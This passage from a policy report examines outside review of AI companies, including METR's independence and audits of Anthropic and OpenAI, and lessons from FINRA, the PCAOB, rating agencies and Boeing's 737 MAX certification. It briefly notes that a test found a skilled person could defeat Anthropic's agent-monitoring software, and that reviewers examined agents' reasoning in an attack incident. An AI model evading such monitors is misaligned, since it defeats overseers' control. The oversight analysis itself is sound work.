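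Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the unredacted report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, as well as to its managers. At level 3, an oversight body would also receive the report and could inspect the audit itself. It could judge whether the redactions were justified, so the public wouldn't have to trust the reviewer alone.

### How independent is METR?

Readers often can't see the evidence behind METR's reviews, so the value of those reviews depends heavily on whether readers can trust METR. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

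As evidence that METR is close to AI companies, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, because an accountant generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

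METR has some protection against financial pressure because it relies on donations, accepts no payment for its assessments and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But companies do give it free credits to use their models, and it uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for reviews. As one reader commented on METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." If a company withdrew its credits and access, much of METR's work would become difficult or impossible.

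METR acknowledges that this affected its work. In the four-company review, it offered the silent exit and didn't challenge more of the redactions partly because it wanted to preserve good relationships. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried that a report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents. This concern influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

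Its main defence is that OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone. The company let outsiders examine an ongoing investigation during an unusually busy period, answered their questions and gave them more data when they found gaps. METR thinks this sets an excellent precedent. If its report had left OpenAI feeling ambushed, the next company with a serious incident might have refused outside review, and the public would have learned even less.

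That argument is reasonable as long as reviews are voluntary. It also means that readers should give more weight to METR's criticisms than to its silence. METR published the view that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion, and later that Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold. The November estimate was awkward for Anthropic too, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported it alongside Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. An organisation that did what Anthropic wanted would be unlikely to have published all this. But when METR doesn't criticise something, readers can't tell whether it found no problem or decided that the problem wasn't worth a dispute.

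Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can't order Anthropic to delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The company compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would solve part of the problem, because reviewers would have less reason to worry about whether a company would invite them back.

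Expertise and consistent methods also matter. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reviewers who use different methods produce results that are hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. She also warned that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Even after eleven weeks, METR couldn't give a single clear figure for Anthropic's acceleration.

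### What the reviewers learned that company reports had not told

The reviews revealed several facts that readers of the companies' own reports probably would not have known. Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed was closer to its limit than the public wording suggested. A test also found that a skilled person could defeat the software that monitored Anthropic's agents, and METR's May report discussed parts of this test for the first time. At OpenAI, outsiders read the agents' reasoning from the attack and reached their own view of the motive. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

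The reviewers also confirmed some of what the companies had said. METR agreed with Anthropic in both 2025 and 2026 that the risks it examined were low. METR's agreement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's assurance alone, because METR had criticised other parts of the company's reasoning and had seen evidence that the public hadn't.

None of these reviews examined whether a company had banned the right users, refused the right applicants or decided appeals fairly. METR's current plans cover misaligned behaviour, the controls on internal agents and the speed of AI research. All seven questions at OpenAI were about the agents and the test.

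But a reviewer could easily adapt the check that the researchers at OpenAI ran on their transcripts. They could pick 100 closed accounts at random and see whether each one appears in the company's list of bans.

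## The record of self-regulation in finance

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the researchers who examined them from the inside in 2026. American finance has relied on private oversight for much longer. Brokerage firms have their own disciplinary body, accounting firms audit the companies that hire them, and rating agencies grade bonds for the borrowers that issue them. Each arrangement has failed badly at least once, and investigators later published much of what went wrong.

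### A disciplinary case at FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. It oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms and 630,000 people registered to work for them. The firms pay for most of its work through fees, and some of their representatives sit on its board alongside members from outside the industry, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Federal law requires brokers to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, examines FINRA.

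A case usually begins when FINRA's examiners or market surveillance staff notice a possible problem, or when a customer complains. Staff refer the matter to the enforcement department, which investigates and tells the firm what it expects to allege. The firm generally has 30 days to reply. A separate staff office, the Office of Disciplinary Affairs, must then approve any settlement or formal complaint.

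A firm that contests the complaint goes before a hearing panel, which may include people from other brokerage firms. The firm can appeal the panel's decision to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has up to 15 members, most of them from outside the industry. After that, it can appeal to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

Few cases get that far because firms settle the overwhelming majority, according to Eckert and Paredes (2026) in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*. FINRA's rules make the council responsible for approving settlements, but the council delegated that job to the Office of Disciplinary Affairs years ago. FINRA staff therefore investigate, negotiate and approve most outcomes without input from the council. The office works separately from the enforcement department. It checks whether the evidence supports the charges and whether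 the penalty fits FINRA's guidelines, but not whether the case was worth bringing. Eckert and Paredes want FINRA to consider returning the approval of settlements to the council.

Eckert and Paredes's review was limited. FINRA commissioned it and excluded hearings and examinations, and the two had no staff to analyse past cases. They say their advice does not come from "data-driven analysis, empirical testing, or an audit". They learned from dozens of meetings how the process looks to the people involved, but they couldn't learn that way how often FINRA punishes the right firm.

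### What FINRA publishes

The counts below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 and from the annual report for 2025, so small changes between 2024 and 2025 may only reflect different counting rules.

| Year | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | Repayments to customers ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 375 | 2 | 2 | $25.2 million |
| 2021 | 269 | 386 | 1 | 3 | $47.0 million |
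| 2022 | 227 | 328 | 7 | 3 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 | 5 | 4 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 | 4 | 4 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 187 | 235 | 1 | 4 | $17.1 million |

FINRA also imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It keeps this money, which could tempt it to fine too heavily. To limit this, it budgets as if it will collect no fines, and its board may spend the money only on certain purposes, such as better examination software and training.

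Adding the $3.4 million of improper gains that FINRA ordered wrongdoers to give up brings the 2025 total to $77.6 million. That is 19% more than the 2024 figure in the annual report ($65.4 million), but only 3% more than the one in the key statistics ($75.6 million). The larger 2024 figure includes cases that FINRA handled for stock exchanges, which may explain the gap. A single large fine can also reverse the trend. Lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland counted a 27% rise in fines against brokerage firms in 2025, but without one $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities, fines would have fallen 15%, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

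Over a longer period, bars have become much rarer. FINRA and its predecessors barred an average of 433 people a year from 2004 to 2008, or about 65 for every 100,000 registered at the end of that period. In 2025 the rate was about 30. Brokers may behave better now, or FINRA may catch less of the misconduct. It may also settle more matters informally, which its counts leave out. Anthropic's totals of banned accounts are hard to interpret for much the same reasons.

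Outsiders can check some of FINRA's enforcement record themselves, because it publishes individual disciplinary cases and names the firms. The law firm CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small brokerages in 2025, 27% more than the year before, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. It also calculated that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020. FINRA denied this and called the true increase "far more modest", according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). CSG Law has a reason to alarm small firms, because it sells its services to firms that FINRA might pursue. But anyone who doubts its count can check it against the published cases, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for the company's 11.4 million bans.

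FINRA's table of key statistics has no line for appeals, so it doesn't give readers an overturn rate.

### What FINRA missed

In 2009, after two enormous frauds, FINRA's board asked a committee of four board members from outside the industry to find out why examiners hadn't caught them. A law firm read examination files from 2003 to 2009 for the committee and conducted 60 interviews with FINRA staff. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) gives a harsh account of what happened.

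R. Allen Stanford's firm sold what it described as certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings of fraud. One was the SEC's Fort Worth office, which sent a five-page letter explaining why the bank's investments could not have earned such consistently high returns. The predecessor's staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities. The only penalty was a $10,000 fine over advertising. Customers had about $1.5 billion in the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion when the SEC stopped the scheme in February 2009.

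FINRA's senior managers in Washington didn't receive the SEC's letter until December 2008. FINRA had no criteria for when staff should report a fraud allegation to senior managers, and no central database of complaints about a firm, so no employee knew of all the warnings. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake if user complaints go to its support desk, researchers' warnings to its security team and classifier flags to a third group.

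Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that anyone had warned FINRA about Bernard Madoff's fraud, which cost investors an estimated $64 billion. Madoff ran the fraudulent business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and his firm told FINRA that it had no customer accounts. FINRA or its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. From 2006 the firm also appeared in a register of investment advisers that FINRA operated for the SEC. This should have contradicted the firm's claim that it had no customer accounts, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to the firm's entries.

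The examiners mostly accepted what the firm told them. Bowsher and colleagues told FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and to check some of that data with banks and outside auditors.

Self-regulation alone doesn't explain these failures. Brokers fund FINRA, but the SEC is a government agency that doesn't depend on them for money, and it missed Madoff's fraud in much the same way. Reviewers working for the SEC (2009) found that its staff had not obtained trading data from an independent source, and that doing so would probably have revealed that the trades were fictitious. Moving the job to a government body would not have helped if its examiners still relied on Madoff's records.

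FINRA has since moved away from routine visits. In 2008 it carried out more than 2,100 scheduled examinations and about 5,000 prompted by a complaint or tip. For 2025 it reports 970 examinations chosen by risk and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause. The categories aren't identical, but the change is in the direction Bowsher and colleagues wanted. They had found routine examinations a poor way to uncover complex fraud.

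### Alpine and the right to review before expulsion

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has tested how much a private regulator may do before the government reviews its decision. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A hearing panel largely agreed in March 2022, ordered Alpine expelled from the industry and told it to repay customers more than $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional.

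In April 2023, while the appeal was undecided, FINRA started a faster proceeding to expel Alpine. It alleged that the firm had broken an earlier order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled brokerage has to stop trading, so it may go out of business before the SEC can correct a mistake. The ruling was narrow and didn't abolish FINRA or stop it from imposing lesser penalties before an SEC review.

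On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, and FINRA filed new rules the same day, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) extended the protection beyond the fast procedure to ordinary disciplinary cases. An expulsion now takes effect only after the SEC finishes its review or the firm misses the deadline to request one. FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member* reports that the SEC has since postponed the expulsion of a crowdfunding business on this basis.

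FINRA's internal appeal continued during this time. In March 2025 its council upheld the expulsion but suspended it pending SEC review, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions* reports that the council also cut the repayment to $802,678, about a third of the original sum. The appeal therefore had a real effect on the sanctions, though it took three years from the panel's decision.

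A federal district judge later dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven counts, because it is a private body under the SEC's control, and found she had no power to decide the eighth. In June 2026 another appeals court ruled for the regulators against a brokerage owner who had never registered with FINRA, but it raised doubts about whether such cases should go to a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

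Delaying a penalty until it has been reviewed protects a firm from being ruined by a mistake, but it also lets a guilty firm keep charging customers in the meantime. An AI company's bans, unlike its releases, can usually be reviewed after they take effect, but a start-up that has built its whole product on Claude could go bankrupt while waiting for a decision.

### How accounting firms reviewed one another

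Auditors examine a company's accounts and tell investors whether the accounts are reliable. Until 2002, every American accounting firm that audited public companies had another firm review its quality controls and a sample of its audits every three years. The large firms reviewed one another, and each knew that a rival it criticised might one day be its reviewer.

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Weeks later, Deloitte & Touche released a review concluding that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance that the firm followed professional standards.

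Deloitte's review of Andersen had not covered the Enron audit. Its conclusion may have been fair for most of Andersen's clients, but investors who took it as a reason to trust every Andersen audit would have been badly misled. Similarly, someone who reviews an AI company's ordinary bans and finds them well documented could miss one disastrous release decision.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year. The SEC appoints its members and approves its standards and budget. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of the company's board must now hire the auditor, rather than the managers whose accounts are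 under review.

The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 29% of the audits it inspected in 2020, 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. A serious deficiency means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right.

These rates don't represent all audits, because inspectors choose many of their cases for being risky or difficult. They also can't show whether auditing is better than it was under peer review, because nobody calculated a comparable rate then. They do show that, even two decades after Enron, inspectors who don't depend on the good opinion of the firms they inspect find many faults.

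The board is less secure than its powers suggest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the board against a constitutional challenge but made it easier for the SEC to remove its members. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. The final law omitted that provision because of Senate rules. The board's chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

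### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. They want it to be a non-profit whose standards need final approval from the government, and they hope it could adapt as quickly as private companies do. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good the audits are.

Only a few organisations can examine an advanced AI model, their staff often know one another, and they will want to work together again. If they accredited each other, they would recreate the system that gave Andersen a clean report. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI evaluators set up an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. That might be the quickest way to start, but a public body should be able to overrule it.

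Deciding what standards the inspectors should apply is a harder problem. A PCAOB inspector can check whether an auditor confirmed a bank balance or counted the stock in a warehouse, because accountants broadly agree that an auditor should. AI evaluators don't agree on how hard to try to get a model to help with a weapon before concluding that it can't. An inspector could still repeat some of the tests and judge whether the auditor's evidence supported its conclusion. METR found serious faults in Anthropic's February risk report largely by reading its argument closely.

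The companies that signed the White House accord may together produce only a handful of audits a year, so an oversight body could inspect every one. It would avoid the PCAOB's problem of drawing conclusions about thousands of audits from a selection of risky ones.

The body would also need protection from political pressure. A government that wants its AI companies to move faster may find a strict inspector inconvenient, and the House came close to abolishing one that accountants had worked with for over 20 years. Long terms for the body's members and a funding source set by law would help, though Congress could still repeal the law.

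### Rating agencies and the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with triple-A as the safest grade. Since the 1970s the borrowers, or the banks that put a bond together, have mostly paid for the grades. They could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the highest grade.

Before 2008, banks bundled risky home loans into securities, and credit rating agencies used their own judgment to give large parts of these securities triple-A ratings. The SEC gained power to supervise the agencies in 2006, but the law barred it from regulating their methods. The public could see the rating and a general description of the method, but could not easily obtain or check the details of the underlying loans.

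House prices then fell, and borrowers stopped paying. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and blamed flawed models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share and a lack of staff. SEC examiners had already reported in 2008 that the agencies struggled with the volume of new deals and often failed to document how they reached a rating.

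Issuers had paid the rating agencies for decades, and the agencies' ratings of ordinary company bonds proved much more reliable than their ratings of mortgage securities. That conflict of interest therefore can't fully explain why the mortgage ratings failed. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, a few banks brought in a large share of the business, and the agencies had little experience of house prices falling across the whole country at once. AI audits are also new, a few large companies would provide most of the business, and nobody has a long record of failures against which to test a method.

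Regulations made the damage worse because they often let banks and other investors hold less capital, or face fewer restrictions, when a security had a high rating. Investors therefore wanted high ratings whether or not they believed them. Governments could create the same problem by rewarding AI companies for passing an audit.

Congress tightened supervision of credit rating agencies in 2010. The SEC now has to examine each registered agency every year and publish a summary of its findings. Issuers still pay for most ratings.

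### What carries over to AI

Some of the remedies from finance would work almost unchanged. An AI company can keep every warning about a model in one place and set rules for when staff must take a warning to senior managers. Reviewers can also look for records that the company doesn't control, such as cloud providers' bills and the notices that banned users have kept. The bills show roughly how much computing the company used, which could reveal a training run it hadn't mentioned.

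But AI reviewers have far fewer such records than financial regulators do. When a broker sells a share, someone else buys it, and a bank or clearing house records the payment. The trades Madoff reported would have been easy to check against other firms' records. FINRA's computers process about 885 billion market events on an average day. A private conversation with a chatbot may leave records only with the company and perhaps the user, and an internal test may leave them only with the company.

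Financial self-regulators also have legal powers that AI reviewers lack. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and expel a firm that refuses. When an AI company refuses a request, METR can only stop working with the company or tell the public that it didn't get what it asked for.

An AI version of FINRA would also depend more heavily on each member. FINRA has 3,200 member firms and can expel one without endangering its budget. If six AI companies paid equal shares for a joint regulator, it would lose a sixth of its income if one left or was expelled, and the experts on its committees would mostly come from the same six companies. It would therefore need outside money, and a government regulator able to overrule it, much sooner than the brokers' regulator did.

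## The record of self-regulation in aviation

Unlike brokerage firms, which pay a separate organisation to police them, American aircraft manufacturers do much of the government's checking themselves, through employees who approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The arrangement goes back more than 50 years, and flying became very safe during that time. It also let through the software behind two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Aviation also has better institutions than most industries for learning from mistakes. Pilots report their own errors to NASA, and an independent board investigates crashes.

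### How Boeing's staff approve Boeing's designs

The FAA has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. It has too few engineers to check everything, and a manufacturer's specialists often know a system better than any official does, so the law lets it delegate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this works at Boeing:

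1. The FAA authorises Boeing to act for it. Boeing appoints about 1,500 employees as "authorized representatives", who are supposed to represent the FAA while Boeing pays and supervises them.
2. Boeing submits plans for showing that the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which approvals to keep and which to delegate.
3. Boeing runs the tests and analyses. An authorised representative, or an FAA engineer if the FAA kept the item, judges whether the results meet the rules.
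4. The FAA reviews some of this work according to risk and certifies the design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate that final check too.

The FAA itself is supposed to approve anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 approval tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees, about half of them engineers.

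Before the current system, which took full effect in 2009, the FAA appointed individual engineers and gave each one a contact at the agency. Now Boeing appoints the engineers, and its managers and advisers pass questions on to the FAA's specialists. This saves the FAA time, but an engineer's concerns can reach a Boeing manager and never get to the FAA.

Delegation doesn't make planes unsafe in general. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit for that record, so it doesn't prove that delegated approval works well. But anyone who argues against delegation has to explain why serious design failures were so rare.

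### How the FAA missed the danger in MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

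People at Boeing had noticed most of the danger years earlier.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing about this test |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and an authorised representative approved | Briefings that mostly presented it that way |
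| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set MCAS off | Not the question |
| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed | Flight-test staff knew, but key engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly | Not the question |

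According to the notes of the 2013 meeting, staff chose the wording because they feared that presenting MCAS as something new could lead to "a greater certification and training impact." Boeing has pointed out that its staff kept the name MCAS, and it gave the FAA some documents that called the system new. But the FAA had little reason to look closely at what seemed to be a small change to familiar software. The agency relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

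The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS, a Boeing flight-control system, but handed it to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The FAA's certification engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash, in October 2018.

Information also got lost inside the FAA and Boeing. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS in 2016, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, although colleagues who worked on test flights did. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing had not sent the FAA updated certification documents on the change. The Boeing chief engineer who approved the redesign later told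 investigators that he hadn't known MCAS relied on a single sensor.

In several of these cases, staying silent broke no rule. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, so a test in which a professional pilot took more than ten seconds should have worried everyone who saw it. But Boeing had no specific duty to send the FAA the result, and none of the four authorised representatives who knew about it sent it.

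The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure could have passed the MAX. The Illinois audits will check AI companies against their own frameworks, so they could fail in the same way.

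AI companies will be tempted to describe new models as extensions of old ones. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe. Someone other than the developer should check the claim of similarity, because a company that decides this for itself has the same power Boeing had when it described MCAS as an extension of an existing system.

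### Pressure on the people who approve

In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. More than 520 took part, and 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had felt it in more than one situation. Among all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee.

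People under pressure may have been more likely to answer the survey, or they may have been too frightened to. If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time and nobody who skipped the survey had felt any pressure, the share who had felt it would still be about 14%, or some 200 people. The survey doesn't show how many of them gave in. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39%, he replied that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. That figure is much less useful, because people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

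FAA staff also reported pressure. In a 2019–20 survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure, including from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation responded, so the true share could be quite different. Still, the House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. Moving an approval from Boeing to the FAA would not have helped much if an FAA manager then gave in to the company.

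The FAA later settled two cases over alleged pressure on Boeing's representatives for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so the settlements equaled about half an hour of that year's gross profit.

### The reforms and Boeing's return to self-certification

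HSToday reports that the FAA kept authority to approve design changes to the MAX when it cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve new representatives individually, and companies face larger penalties for interfering with them. The act doesn't end delegation, and Boeing still pays the representatives.

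The act also required an independent panel to review how manufacturers use their delegated authority. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations: 44 to Boeing, 7 to the FAA and 2 to both. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted them all. The panel thought that Boeing's changes to who supervised representatives had made it harder for managers to retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

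By then Boeing had had another serious accident. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in a six-week FAA audit of production, *The New York Times* reported. The FAA also capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month. The accident came from a fault in assembly, not design, so fixing the approval of software wouldn't have prevented it.

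Boeing has since regained the right to make the final check on its planes, which the FAA took away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks from September 2025, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify every plane of both types. By then, the limit on MAX production had risen to 47 a month. The decision covers finished planes, not the approval of new designs, the stage at which MCAS passed despite its flaws.

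The FAA's evidence was that its inspectors and Boeing's had made similar findings. That is better than relying on Boeing's word, but the two groups worked in alternating weeks, so they mostly checked different planes. The evidence would have been more convincing if FAA inspectors had rechecked some of Boeing's planes without seeing Boeing's results. There was also reason for caution because in September 2025, the month the alternating weeks began, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a MAX to meet a delivery schedule, although the representative had judged that the plane didn't meet the standards.

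The gradual return of authority is still a sensible model for AI. A regulator could examine every major release from a company at first, then alternate with the company's own reviewers and compare the results, and take the authority back after a serious failure. But with only a few releases a year, the regulator would need a long time to learn whether the company's reviewers were reliable. The method would work much faster for user bans, which are far more frequent.

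### Reporting a mistake to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has no power to punish them, so it took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. A report passes through several steps:

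1. The reporter describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It also removes names, airlines and other identifying details from the report.
4. If the report describes a hazard that needs quick attention, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

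NASA publishes a selection of the reports in a searchable database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter.

If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't normally impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who has the returned strip. This protection applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes on reports of those with the name attached.

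NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received roughly 100,000 reports a year in recent years, and more than two million since 1976. People would probably not have kept reporting in such numbers if NASA had often revealed their identities.

### What airlines collect

Many airlines run their own programmes, in which employees report safety problems to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The committee knows who made the report, so it can investigate in more depth than NASA can. It decides by consensus whether to accept a report and how to respond, which may include giving a pilot extra training or changing a confusing procedure. The airline agrees not to discipline people over accepted reports, and the FAA agrees not to fine them or suspend their licences. These protections don't cover reckless or criminal behaviour.

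Airlines also download data from their planes after ordinary flights and search it for events such as a landing approach that was too fast. A small group of "gatekeepers", often chosen by the pilots' union, can match a flight to its crew and call them to ask what happened. Managers see the data without names. Airlines send data from both kinds of programme, with identities removed, to a shared database that the non-profit MITRE runs for the FAA. The public can't read the database, and the law lets the FAA withhold the data. Airlines would probably share it less freely if reporters could see it.

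### Why the number of reports can't measure safety

NASA warns readers not to use its reports to estimate how often something happens. People report when they choose to, nobody verifies most of the accounts, and several people may report one event. The protection from penalties also affects what people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more reason to report it than a mistake nobody else could have seen, because the pilot knows a controller may have noticed.

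Suppose pilots make a certain mistake 1,000 times a year and report 10% of the cases, so NASA receives 100 reports. The airlines then improve their training, which halves the mistakes to 500, and encourage pilots to report them, which raises the share reported to 40%. NASA now receives 200 reports, twice as many as before, even though flying has become safer.

Flight data and radar avoid much of this problem because they record events whether or not anyone reports them. They also supply the total number of flights, which reports alone do not. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024. In about 944,000 airline takeoffs and landings, they found 15,214 occasions (about 1.6% of the total) when a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical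 mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The FAA had access to these records before the collision but hadn't acted on the pattern, so collecting data was not enough. No one can say how much of aviation's long decline in deaths is due to shared data, because better engines, cockpit warnings and training arrived over the same decades. The reporting systems have had a narrower success in persuading people to disclose mistakes that could otherwise have stayed secret.

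Appeals against an AI company's bans, like pilots' reports, depend on someone coming forward. A random sample of bans is closer to flight data, which can be checked even if nobody reports a problem.

### How the Safety Board investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. It finds the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it has no power to make rules or impose fines for unsafe flying.

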